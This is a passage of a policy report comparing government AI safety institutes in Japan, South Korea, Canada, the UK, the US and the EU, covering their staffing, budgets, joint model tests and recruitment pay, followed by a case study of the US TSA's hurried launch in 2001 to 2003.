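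In September 2024, seven months after it opened, the institute published two guides for companies that develop or provide AI systems. One explains what to consider in a safety evaluation, and the other covers red-teaming. The institute revised both in March 2025 and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide after trying them on a prototype.

Japan's guides help companies test AI, but they contain no results for a frontier model. UK AISI produced its first results about a year after its predecessor was announced. Japan produced useful guides in a similar time, but writing guides requires far fewer people than testing models and no access to unreleased ones. Comparing only the dates of "first outputs" would therefore make Japan look as fast as Britain.

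The institute released its own evaluation software in September 2025, 19 months after opening. Anyone can use the program and its test questions, or adapt them to a particular business. About ten companies then joined a group to suggest improvements.

Japan AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in both January 2025 and March 2026, according to its second annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). In both annual reports, the institute complains about a shortage of AI specialists and about the limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. Setting it up as what the reports call a "virtual organisation" let Japan open the institute in two months, but according to the reports, its members follow different rules for handling information and its many layers of governance make it hard to react quickly.

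In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) published a harsher assessment in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute (AISI). It concluded that the institute had too few people and resources to develop evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. The institute used the results of national laboratories but could not direct their work, and it had not examined models for backdoors or deliberate political manipulation. According to the plan, the institute therefore produced only guides for companies.

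The software released in September 2025 is consistent with this assessment, because the Cabinet Office explained that the institute had paid NEC and other firms to build it, a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers, and had then published it under its own name. The institute also shared a data set for safer Japanese-language models with other countries, but the National Institute of Informatics had created it. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress weaknesses, and the assessment leaves out the institute's work on international standards. Its main point is still convincing, since the institute says in its own report that it has yet to build the ability to evaluate models.

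### Japan's attempt to catch up with Britain

On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to expand the institute towards 200 people, which she described as the British level. A committee of her party had called the same day for an immediate staff increase from 30 to 60. The committee also wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release.

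The government backed this with ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, this is about $59 million, or almost six times the American unit's regular annual allocation. The sums are not fully comparable, because some of Japan's money goes to another research institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The rest covers work such as testing Japanese-language answers, writing guidelines for AI agents and preparing a test environment for frontier models.

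Under the staffing plan, the institute would have 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. That would be half the number Prime Minister Takaichi ordered, more than two years after her order. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also had jobs at the IPA or RIKEN. It had asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years. If all 13 came and nobody left, the institute would still need to hire 16 people to reach 60. Only some of the 13 would work on evaluation or security, and three would handle tasks such as budgets, contracts and recruitment.

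Access to models was another problem. Japan signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information about evaluations, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI was heading, but the published terms do not guarantee access to models before release.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, made the issue more urgent in spring 2026. On 19 June, six months after adopting its first national AI plan, Japan's government published a draft revision that gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models (Computer Weekly, *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*, 2026). It proposed working more closely with developers and foreign governments to get access to the latest models (Asia Today, *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*). The Cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July (The Nation, *Japan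 strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*).

The secretariat also changed. In March it had six teams, covering strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. In July it had three, including one for evaluation and research, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). This fits the new mandate, but the team chart does not show how many testers the institute has. More testers would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 that September, because Anthropic withheld it from testers abroad.

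### South Korea and Canada after the launch

South Korea's institute gained a firmer legal basis than Japan's soon after it opened. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act provides for an AI safety institute, according to the OECD. In Japan, the government would have to change the law even to make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute.

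Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that funding for South Korea's institute would also rise sharply in 2026. He planned to use the money to expand testing and work more closely with partners such as the American company Scale AI.

Some of the institute's best-documented work is analysis of what other people say about AI. Its quarterly forecast reports, first published in August 2025, extract keywords from news coverage and measure how central each is in the network of terms that appear together. The experts who write them then develop scenarios from the results. In the fourth report, "governance" ranked first on all three measures of centrality, according to Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026). The reports may help officials follow the debate, but they provide no evidence about how any AI model behaves. The institute also published a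 Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report in March 2026, with examples of Korean laws and technology, as Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced.

In July 2025 the Canadian and British institutes launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The Japanese Cabinet Office estimated its initial funding at about ¥3 billion. UK AISI reported that by February 2026 the project's partners had raised the total to £27 million and selected 60 projects. Such a fund suits an institute that relies on outside researchers, because the institute can support many of them without first hiring a large team. But the fund does little to help the government test a new model at short notice.

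There are no firm staff counts for the institutes in France, India and Singapore, so it is unclear whether they grew in 2026. Singapore's institute was active in January, when the country held another of its international red-teaming challenges. Japan sent people from its institute and from private security companies to the event.

### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes' main joint project, an international network, also began at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Korea AISI dates the leaders' agreement to start the network to that day. The network first met in San Francisco in November, with nine countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US) and the European Commission taking part. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul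 statement but did not become founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

The members adopted a mission statement in San Francisco and set up three strands of work, on AI-generated content, joint testing and risk assessment. They also presented their first joint test there. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on general knowledge, languages and its tendency to invent facts that are not in a text it has been given. They wanted to see whether different institutes could run the same test and get comparable results. Small differences in how a team sets up a test can change a model's score, so governments need to agree on the setup before they can rely on each other's findings.

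Singapore led the second test, in which teams from nine members examined two downloadable models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers, and its reliability also varied by language. A government therefore cannot trust the results of a translated English test graded only by a model. The exercise gave smaller institutes a useful role, because a Kenyan or Korean team can notice a misleading translation that British testers would miss. The network published a first account in February 2025 and the detailed report in June.

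The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyber attacks. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of downloadable and closed models. They studied problems with the testing methods instead of ranking the models, because researchers had little experience of testing agents. For example, an agent can succeed or fail in many ways over a long task, so testers have to look at its steps as well as the final result.

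These exercises did not require a large staff in each country or access to unreleased models, so new institutes could use them to gain experience quickly. For the same reason, governments cannot use the results to determine whether the next frontier model is safe to release.

The network met again in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver in July. At its fourth meeting, in San Diego in December, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with theirs. Kim had told Yoo in October that institutes were paying more attention to security risks such as malicious use, and that the network's members still cooperated closely despite changes in American policy. Britain took over coordination of the network from the US.

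In February 2026 the network published a paper on points of agreement and open questions in AI evaluation. Its members agreed, for instance, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, but they had not yet worked out how to measure AI in real uses. They also met in India during that country's AI summit. The list of ten members that Japan AISI published in July did not include India, even though India had hosted the meeting and had announced its own institute 18 months earlier.

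Some members now cooperate in pairs. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. The South Korean team presented its work on evaluating models and on red-teaming systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

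## How the bodies recruited: pay, hiring rules and secondments

Governments that wanted to test frontier models had to compete with AI companies for a small group of specialists, and the companies paid several times a civil servant's salary. The main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute is a pro-Trump think tank that campaigns for easier hiring, but journalists at Transformer described a similar gap in 2025, reporting that technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year.

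In autumn 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. It cited the prestige of the leading AI organisations and the chance to learn there, as well as their salaries.

Slow hiring also makes it harder for governments to compete with companies for researchers. A civil service usually has to advertise a post, compare the candidates by fixed criteria and vet the one it chooses. These steps protect against favouritism, but they can take months, and a researcher with another offer may not wait.

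### Britain's technical allowance

UK AISI raised its salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. Its specialist posts are outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs because they require deep knowledge of frontier AI. Its August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
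|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of total pay, and the government pays pension contributions only on the base salary. A researcher on £145,000 therefore receives a contribution of about £21,600 a year, or 28.97% of the £74,605 base. If the whole salary counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

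These are high salaries for public research in Britain. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered a security engineer between £45,505 and £51,465 on a two-year contract. UK AISI's base salary at level 4 falls within that range, but the allowance brings the total to at least £85,000.

The top of the AI Security Institute's pay scale stayed at £145,000 between 2025 and 2026. A 2025 advert, reposted as IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered that total with a smaller base salary and a larger allowance than in 2026. The larger 2026 base adds about £1,700 to the annual pension contribution. The institute can pay more in exceptional cases, and said in another 2025 advert, *Research Director*, that it would consider doing so.

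Even £145,000 is far less than a leading company pays, so the institute depends on people who want the job for other reasons. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". In its adverts, the institute emphasises freedom from pressure to build products, influence on government, and early access to unreleased models, which few academics could get at a university.

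### Exceptions to open competition

British departments normally have to hire through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, let DSIT make exceptions for UK AISI, as it explained in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). When the institute improved its procedures and reporting, the Commission increased the number of exceptions DSIT could use. The Commission publishes all the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

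Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the process had enabled it to "compete successfully" for technical specialists in demand worldwide. She had helped to design the process she was praising, but the regulator has since extended it to other organisations, which suggests that the regulator was satisfied with the results. It is unclear how many weeks the exceptions saved.

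An exception to the hiring rules helps most when a manager already knows whom to hire. It suits a new body that needs a few well-known experts quickly, but does little to help it find good people its founders don't know. Applicants for advertised technical posts still have to submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews.

### Foreign recruits, professors and secondees

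UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the stricter civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in Britain. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, the American who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard.

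Candidates who meet the nationality rule may still need several years of residence in Britain to pass security vetting. According to the careers page, the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. The August 2026 advert set a stricter standard for a mid-level clearance, normally five years. Not every post requires vetting, but a researcher who has just moved from California could get a visa and still be unable to do some of the most sensitive work.

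The institute also hoped that its San Francisco office would help it recruit people where they already lived, but it is unclear whether it has. In November 2026 the institute's careers page listed jobs in London and six other British cities but did not mention San Francisco.

Part-time and temporary arrangements brought in people who would not have taken a permanent government job. Yarin Gal was able to become research director because he could keep his post at Oxford. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment, a temporary posting in which a person stays employed by another organisation. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute also agreed to create secondment routes with its Canadian counterpart.

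Such people can start quickly but also leave quickly, because a professor may go back to full-time teaching and a secondee's employer may want its specialist back. By November 2026 the careers page listed both Gal and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's best-known recruit from Google DeepMind, as former leaders.

The institute has repeatedly filled its top posts with people who were there near the beginning, such as Leung and the current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They are hard to replace because few people know both AI and Whitehall. The August 2026 advert promised recruits that they would work with the prime minister's AI adviser, a post that Leung left the following month.

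### Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Recruiting from the AI industry also brings conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he became chair. The New York Times noted in May 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion. Shares worth $100,000 at the lower valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the higher one, before dilution from newly issued shares.

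According to its first report, the Frontier AI Taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments, along with the business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs officials take after leaving government. These rules protect the credibility of the tests. A tester with shares in a developer could profit from a favourable result, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to offend it.

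Rules that require staff to sell shares make government service more expensive for the people the institute wants to hire. An engineer who has spent five years at an AI company may lose far more by selling shares early than by accepting a lower salary. An academic without shares doesn't face this cost, which may be one reason universities were such an important source of senior recruits.

### The federal pay ceiling

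In the United States, NIST had some freedom over pay and hiring long before it had an AI institute. Most federal agencies use the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. NIST introduced its own system in 1987, according to Nextgov's *NIST Looks to Speed Hiring* (2011). NIST's *Section 1*, a guide for applicants, describes four career paths, including one for scientists and engineers, with five broad pay bands in each. NIST also ties raises and bonuses to performance and takes private-sector pay into account.

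But the bands have the same ceiling as the General Schedule. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), the pay chart for the Washington area, puts it at $197,200, the salary at the top step of GS-15. Broad bands can help NIST offer a talented young engineer more than a rigid grade would allow, but they don't help with a senior researcher who would already be at the ceiling.

According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency may pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency. But salary and bonuses together normally could not exceed $250,600 in 2025. A 25% bonus on a salary of $195,200 brings total pay to $244,000. A 50% bonus would bring it to $292,800, but the cap reduces this to $250,600, so OPM's approval adds only $6,600.

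The Institute for Progress argues that the centre needs to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than GS-15 allows. It could appoint them to special senior scientific posts or through the excepted service, which covers hiring outside the usual competitive rules. The centre would still have to fund the higher salaries. The think tank assumes that an employee costs 1.8 times their salary, so someone on $250,600 would cost about $451,000 a year. The centre's entire $15 million would pay for 33 such people, nine fewer than at the GS-15 maximum.

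A new pay scheme can also take years to set up. In 2014 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to create what became the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which bases pay on specialists' skills and the labour market instead of General Schedule grades. The department opened it seven years later, in 2021. At the same pace, if the AI Safety Institute had received a similar power when it was announced in 2023, it would have made its first appointments under the scheme in 2030.

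### Direct hire and temporary postings

NIST could skip some of the usual steps in choosing candidates. In 2011 it began a one-year trial of direct-hire authority for scientists and engineers in the third pay band and above. This authority lets managers appoint qualified people without the normal ranking process. A later notice, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019), extended it to information technology managers, general engineers and general physical scientists. ExecutiveGov reported that managers could bypass several hiring preferences, such as those for veterans.

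Direct hire makes it easier to select a candidate but does not give anyone a reason to apply. The America First Policy Institute makes this point even though it wants simpler hiring rules. US AISI had direct-hire powers from the beginning, yet it took more than five months to announce its first prominent outside researcher. NIST's public vacancies are also open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies.

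The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency temporarily borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with their employers. The Institute for Progress regards these postings as a stopgap that could not sustain even a smaller version of the centre. They also exclude the companies where most of the experience is. The America First Policy Institute wants to expand a Pentagon exchange programme that accepts people from companies. That would reach more specialists, but the government would have to keep each developer's employees away from tests of that developer's models and its rivals'.

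Federal ethics rules may require a company researcher who joins the government as a regular employee to sell most shares in technology companies, and the America First Policy Institute reports that this deters people from applying. A former employer can also become a political liability, as it did for Collin Burns.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that the centre needed to be able to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and that this required resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short government posts do attract interest. OPM's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, offers one- to two-year posts in cohorts of 1,000 and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. However, expressing interest takes little effort, and probably only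 a few of those people could test a frontier model. Agencies also have to pay the fellows' salaries, so the programme does not solve the centre's budget problem.

### Contract agents in Brussels

The EU AI Office plans to fill its 2027 posts with contract agents, who are temporary employees of the European Commission. Their contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a maximum of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules also apply to them.

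The Commission keeps applicants in a database and searches it when a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to take the test or attend an interview, but neither commits it to an offer. An applicant who met the September 2026 deadline could therefore wait almost four months for the first of the 2027 posts to open, and almost 16 months for the last.

Transformer reported AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax. MEP Michael McNamara said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from companies. UK AISI solved this problem with its allowance, which adds to a recruit's pay without raising their base salary.

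Nationality narrows the Commission's choice of recruits in two ways. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones without an EU passport. The Commission is also under pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Baneth did not think a formal rule required this and suspected an unspoken political wish for diverse perspectives. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface considered the pool of European AI talent very small to begin with, and noted that many people in it preferred the United States or European AI centres such as London and Paris to Brussels.

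Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, said some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for the AI Office. The Commission can also borrow national experts, who remain employees of their home governments. These experts can bring experience of enforcing rules, but national administrations have few frontier AI specialists to lend.

### One researcher with four offers

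A hypothetical mid-career researcher applies to all three testing bodies and a frontier developer on the same day. She has lived in London for six years and speaks English and French. She needs both her American and Irish passports, because NIST's public vacancies require US citizenship and the AI Office requires EU citizenship.

The salaries in the table come from the sources above, with pounds converted at about $1.33. The American salary is the ordinary maximum. The waiting times are assumptions, although Transformer reported that hiring at the AI Office takes several months.

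| Employer | Annual pay | Time to offer (assumed) | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | $140,000–$153,000 | 2 months | At least 1 year (assumed from the research director advert) |
| US testing unit | $197,200 | 3 months | 2 years (assumed) |
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000, with little tax | 5 months | 1 year, extendable to 6 |
| Frontier developer | $500,000 | 1 month | Open-ended (assumed) |

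The company's offer arrives first. If she turns it down and waits another four months for the AI Office with no other income, she gives up about $167,000, more than the highest annual salary the office advertises. Two years at UK AISI would pay her roughly $700,000 less than two years at the company, not counting any growth in the value of the company's shares.

The American unit makes the highest public pay offer. UK AISI's top technical salary of £145,000 (about $193,000) is slightly below the American ceiling, yet Britain built a much larger team, so higher maximum pay cannot explain the difference. More likely reasons are that Britain had more money for posts, recruited from almost any country and had strong support from the prime minister.

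Short tours also make hiring speed important long after a body opens. Suppose a testing body has 100 technical posts and each person stays for two years. If filling a vacancy takes two months, each post is empty for two months out of every 26, so about eight posts are vacant at any time. If it takes six months, about 20 are vacant. If people stayed for four years, about 11 would be vacant, even if hiring still took six months.

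## Three US agencies launched quickly: the TSA, the CFPB and CISA

The US government has started agencies quickly before, and auditors later examined the results in detail. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired tens of thousands of airport screeners within a year of its founding law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) prepared for a year inside the Treasury before it received its main powers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could work from its first day because it was an existing directorate with a new name and status.

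### The TSA's one-year deadline

Until the attacks of September 2001, private contractors screened passengers at American airports. They struggled to keep staff, and lost the equivalent of 105% of their workforce in an average year, probably because of low pay and poor training, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). In tests that the TSA ran before its own screeners had replaced most of the contractors' staff, screeners missed fake weapons and explosives almost a quarter of the time, as GAO (2002) reported. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the federal government for Congress.)

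President George W. Bush signed the law that created the TSA on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the 11 September attacks. U.S. Congress' *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) placed the agency in the Department of Transportation and gave it 30 days to set qualifications for screeners, 60 days to plan their training, three months to take over civil aviation security and one year to put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports. It also had until the end of 2002 to get enough machines to check all hold baggage for explosives.

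The law set the date but required only "a sufficient number" of screeners. Officials first estimated that they needed 30,000 and ended up with about twice as many.

Congress also removed obstacles that normally slow a new agency. The TSA could use the personnel and purchasing systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was already exempt from many civil service rules. A separate clause let the head of the TSA hire, pay, discipline and dismiss screeners "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In urgent cases the agency could issue security rules without inviting comments or analysing their costs.

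These freedoms affected pay within months. Mead (2002), the Transportation Department's inspector general, noted in *Key Challenges Facing the Transportation Security Administration* that the agency could hire people at any point in broad pay bands. He found that 162 of the first 313 employees who were not screeners earned more than $100,000, as did 31 of the 39 lawyers. He was also concerned that the agency's air marshals, the armed guards on passenger planes, were coming from other law enforcement agencies that paid less.

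Funding was plentiful but often late. The TSA estimated that it needed $6.8 billion for fiscal 2002 and had received $2.4 billion when it asked Congress for more. In spring 2002 the administration transferred $760 million from the federal disaster agency to keep the TSA from exceeding its legal spending limit. A new fee on air tickets was expected to raise only about $900 million that year.

### From 12 employees to 56,000

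The TSA started with 12 employees, according to the *Review of the Transportation Security Administration’s Management Controls* (2005) by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which the TSA joined in March 2003. Executives on loan from companies and other agencies led much of the early work through "Go-Teams", each of which handled one requirement of the law. The agency also inherited 1,034 people from the FAA. It took over the private screening companies' contracts in February 2002, so the existing screeners kept the checkpoints open while it recruited their replacements.

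Recruitment began slowly. By 1 June, more than halfway through the year, the TSA had 1,248 passenger screeners, less than 3% of the number it reported in November.

| Date in 2002 | Screeners | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1,248 | Passenger screeners hired |
| 13 July | 2,475 | Passenger screeners in post; another 4,000 had accepted offers |
| 10 September | nearly 32,000 | Passenger screeners hired, about half of them on the payroll |
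| 18 November | more than 44,000 | Passenger screeners, as the government announced |
| 31 December | 56,267 | Passenger and baggage screeners |

The September figure comes from the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Hearing on Airport Security* (2002). The TSA added about 12,000 passenger screeners in the ten weeks before the deadline if "hired" means everyone who had accepted a job, or about 28,000 if it means only people on the payroll. Also in September, Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002) put the number hired at 26,300, up from about 10,000 in early July. The July figure is four times the number of people in post on 13 July, so it must have included others, such as people with job offers.

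Applicants were harder to find than the TSA had expected. At Baltimore/Washington International, the first airport it converted, only 36% of the qualified applicants it contacted came to be assessed, and a third of those passed, yielding 12 recruits for every 100 people contacted. In New York, 61% of those who completed the initial computer test of English and general aptitude failed it (Stefani, 2002, *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*). By mid-July, three weeks after recruitment opened for the city's three main airports, 368 people had accepted jobs there, out of about 2,300 needed.

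Training also had to fit the deadline. The law required 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours on the job, whereas Mead gave the usual European standard as 80 hours and six months. The training contractor, Lockheed Martin, did not have to supply X-ray machines, so new screeners practised at checkpoints that had closed for the night. At one course in New York, the contractor expected 127 trainees, but only 63 arrived, and 21 of those were not on the list.

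The TSA overcame these problems mainly by recruiting on a huge scale. It opened assessment centres across the country and hired about 5,000 screeners a week at the peak in autumn 2002. On 18 November the government announced that it had met the deadline at the country's 429 major airports. It had chosen the agency's workforce from 1.4 million candidates, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). Screeners needed a high school diploma or suitable experience, so the agency could recruit from a far larger pool than a body that tests frontier models can.

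Steven Kelman, a professor of public management at Harvard, told CBS News that the TSA's launch was probably one of the biggest mobilisations of a civilian agency in history. But the TSA did not meet every deadline in the law. In September 2002 it had hired only 440 of the 22,000 baggage screeners it thought it needed, and it admitted that up to 35 airports would not have their explosive detection machines in time. Congress then gave such airports until the end of 2003.

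### A $104 million contract that cost $741 million

NCS Pearson recruited the screeners. The TSA invited bids on 18 January 2002, 60 days after the law, and signed the contract on 25 February. The agency could not say how many screeners it wanted, so it told bidders to assume anything from 28,000 to more than 50,000. NCS Pearson offered to hire 30,000 in 32 weeks for $104 million, using its existing test centres.

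Because so much was undecided, a fixed price made no sense, and the government agreed to pay for hours worked. Under this kind of contract, the customer carries most of the risk and has to supervise the work closely. In February the TSA had one contracting officer, who was also responsible for several other large contracts.

Within a month, the agency changed the plan and told NCS Pearson to set up about 150 temporary centres, so that applicants could take all their tests in one day, within two hours' drive of their local airport. The inspector general found no analysis of what this would cost or whether the company's own centres would have been good enough. The auditors also could not find out who made the decision, because officials had given many instructions orally or by email.

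NCS Pearson did not receive the schedule for the airports until 14 June. By then the TSA wanted about 58,000 screeners, plus a reserve of approved candidates to replace those who left. The company had about 13 weeks to find them.

| | Plan, February 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 35,000 | about 328,000 |
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Contract cost | $104 million | $741 million |
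| Cost per person assessed | about $3,000 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per screener hired | about $3,500 | about $13,200 |

The last two rows, calculated from the figures above them, suggest that the number of assessments contributed more to the overrun than the price of each one. NCS Pearson had expected to assess six people for every five hired, but it assessed 29 for every five. Some applicants failed, and others passed but went into the reserve. The company approved about 129,000 people, more than twice as many as the TSA hired in 2002.

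The press paid more attention to the hotels. NCS Pearson assessed 170 people and recruited 51 at a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado, at a cost of $39,727 per screener. The company's agent had considered 13 hotels in four towns, but most were not available for long enough and many could not install a fast data connection in time. Telluride accounted for about $1.7 million, a tiny part of the total. In Topeka, Kansas, the company spent more than $143,000 on each of four recruits. Remote airports were expensive because the company had to open a whole centre to fill a handful of jobs.

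The TSA knew by April 2002 that the contract might cost $542 million. The agency doubted the company's estimates but told the company to carry on and do whatever was necessary to meet the deadline, even without approved funding. It raised the contract's limit to $154 million on 6 September, $344 million on 30 September and $660 million on 4 November. The TSA's accounts lagged behind, at one point by $303 million, so managers could not tell how much money they had left.

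Defense Department auditors later questioned $298 million of the costs because of inadequate paperwork, and declined to say whether the total was reasonable. In December 2004 the TSA settled for $741 million, $144 million less than NCS Pearson had billed. The inspector general could not estimate what the original approach would have cost with 58,000 posts to fill. Much of the increase would probably have happened anyway, but a few months of planning could have prevented some of it.

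### Screeners who started before their checks

The TSA checked its recruits more thoroughly than the airlines' contractors had. It planned to compare each recruit's fingerprints with criminal records, which usually took two or three days. A company called ChoicePoint would search for debts, local convictions and links to terrorism, which took seven to ten days. Slower checks of references and government records would follow once the screener had started work.

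The TSA was soon hiring screeners faster than it could complete even the quick checks. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found that about two thirds of the screeners in a sample had started work before anyone had ruled on their fingerprint results. On 31 May 2003, more than six months after the deadline, the agency employed 53,505 screeners, and more than half had at least one check outstanding.

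| Check | Finished | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 52,490 | 1,015 |
| ChoicePoint, first phase | 51,935 | 1,570 |
| ChoicePoint, second phase | 12,429 | 41,076 |
| Government records | 18,025 | 35,480 |

TSA staff found some of the missing cases in February 2003, when they collected more than 500 boxes from NCS Pearson, whose contract had ended. The boxes held unsorted original forms for more than 20,000 screeners. The company had never sent the forms to the federal personnel office, so thousands of checks had not begun. Meanwhile, contractors had checked thousands of applicants whom the TSA did not employ. The inspector general put the cost of these unnecessary checks at more than $7 million.

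The TSA was sometimes slow to dismiss screeners who failed a check. At one airport, 12 of 13 disqualified screeners kept active badges for between 89 and 255 days after the TSA rejected their fingerprint results. The agency also dismissed some screeners by mistake. Between about March and July 2003, 309 screeners challenged their dismissals, and the TSA reinstated 129 of them.

The danger these mistakes caused is harder to judge. One airport operator repeated the fingerprint checks and identified 38 screeners it considered unfit. The inspector general found that only one of them had a clearly disqualifying conviction. Most of the others had been arrested, but the records did not show the outcome, and the TSA disqualified ten of them after further research. Under orders from Congress, the agency had largely cleared the backlog by 1 October 2003, more than ten months after it declared that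 it had met the hiring deadline.

### Did federal screeners find more weapons?

Screener turnover fell under the TSA, to an average of 14% a year (Berrick, 2004, *Aviation Security*) from 105% at the earlier contractors. At eight of the busiest airports, however, it ranged from 15% to 36%.

The TSA had also hired too many screeners at some airports and too few at others, so it planned to cut 6,000 posts between spring and September 2003. Meanwhile, managers at busy airports still relied on overtime. Congress then limited the workforce to the equivalent of 45,000 full-time screeners. Staff shortages and broken machines also kept the TSA from checking all hold baggage with the explosive detection equipment it had installed.

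There is much less evidence that the new workforce was better at its main task. In September 2003, Government Executive's *TSA screeners lack training, supervision* reported that the agency had dismissed about 3% of its 50,000 screeners, or about 1,500 people, for failing tests. The dismissals show that the agency had begun to enforce a standard, but screeners at three airports told the magazine that they had received no refresher training.

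Congress had allowed for a comparison by letting five airports keep private screeners. But ten months after the hiring deadline, the TSA still had not decided how to measure their performance, GAO (2003) found. When a consulting firm later compared the two groups, private screeners did better at Kansas City and about the same at San Francisco. The data from the other three airports were too limited to show any difference, according to The Washington Times (2004). The study is therefore not evidence that federal employees were better at finding weapons, though two airports are too few to prove that they were worse.

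Covert tests continued to reveal weaknesses. The DHS inspector general ran eight such audits after 2004 and called the summer 2015 results "troubling and disappointing" (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). Because the problems lasted more than a decade, a rushed first year is unlikely to explain all of them. Screening is difficult, monotonous work, and attackers change their methods. But the TSA had also built its workforce before it had a reliable way to measure how well that workforce could perform.

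Recruitment contracts remained a weak point for the TSA. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that the agency, with a workforce of nearly 66,000, was still relying on an earlier personnel contract almost two decades after its launch. That contract had cost an additional $129 million since January 2017.

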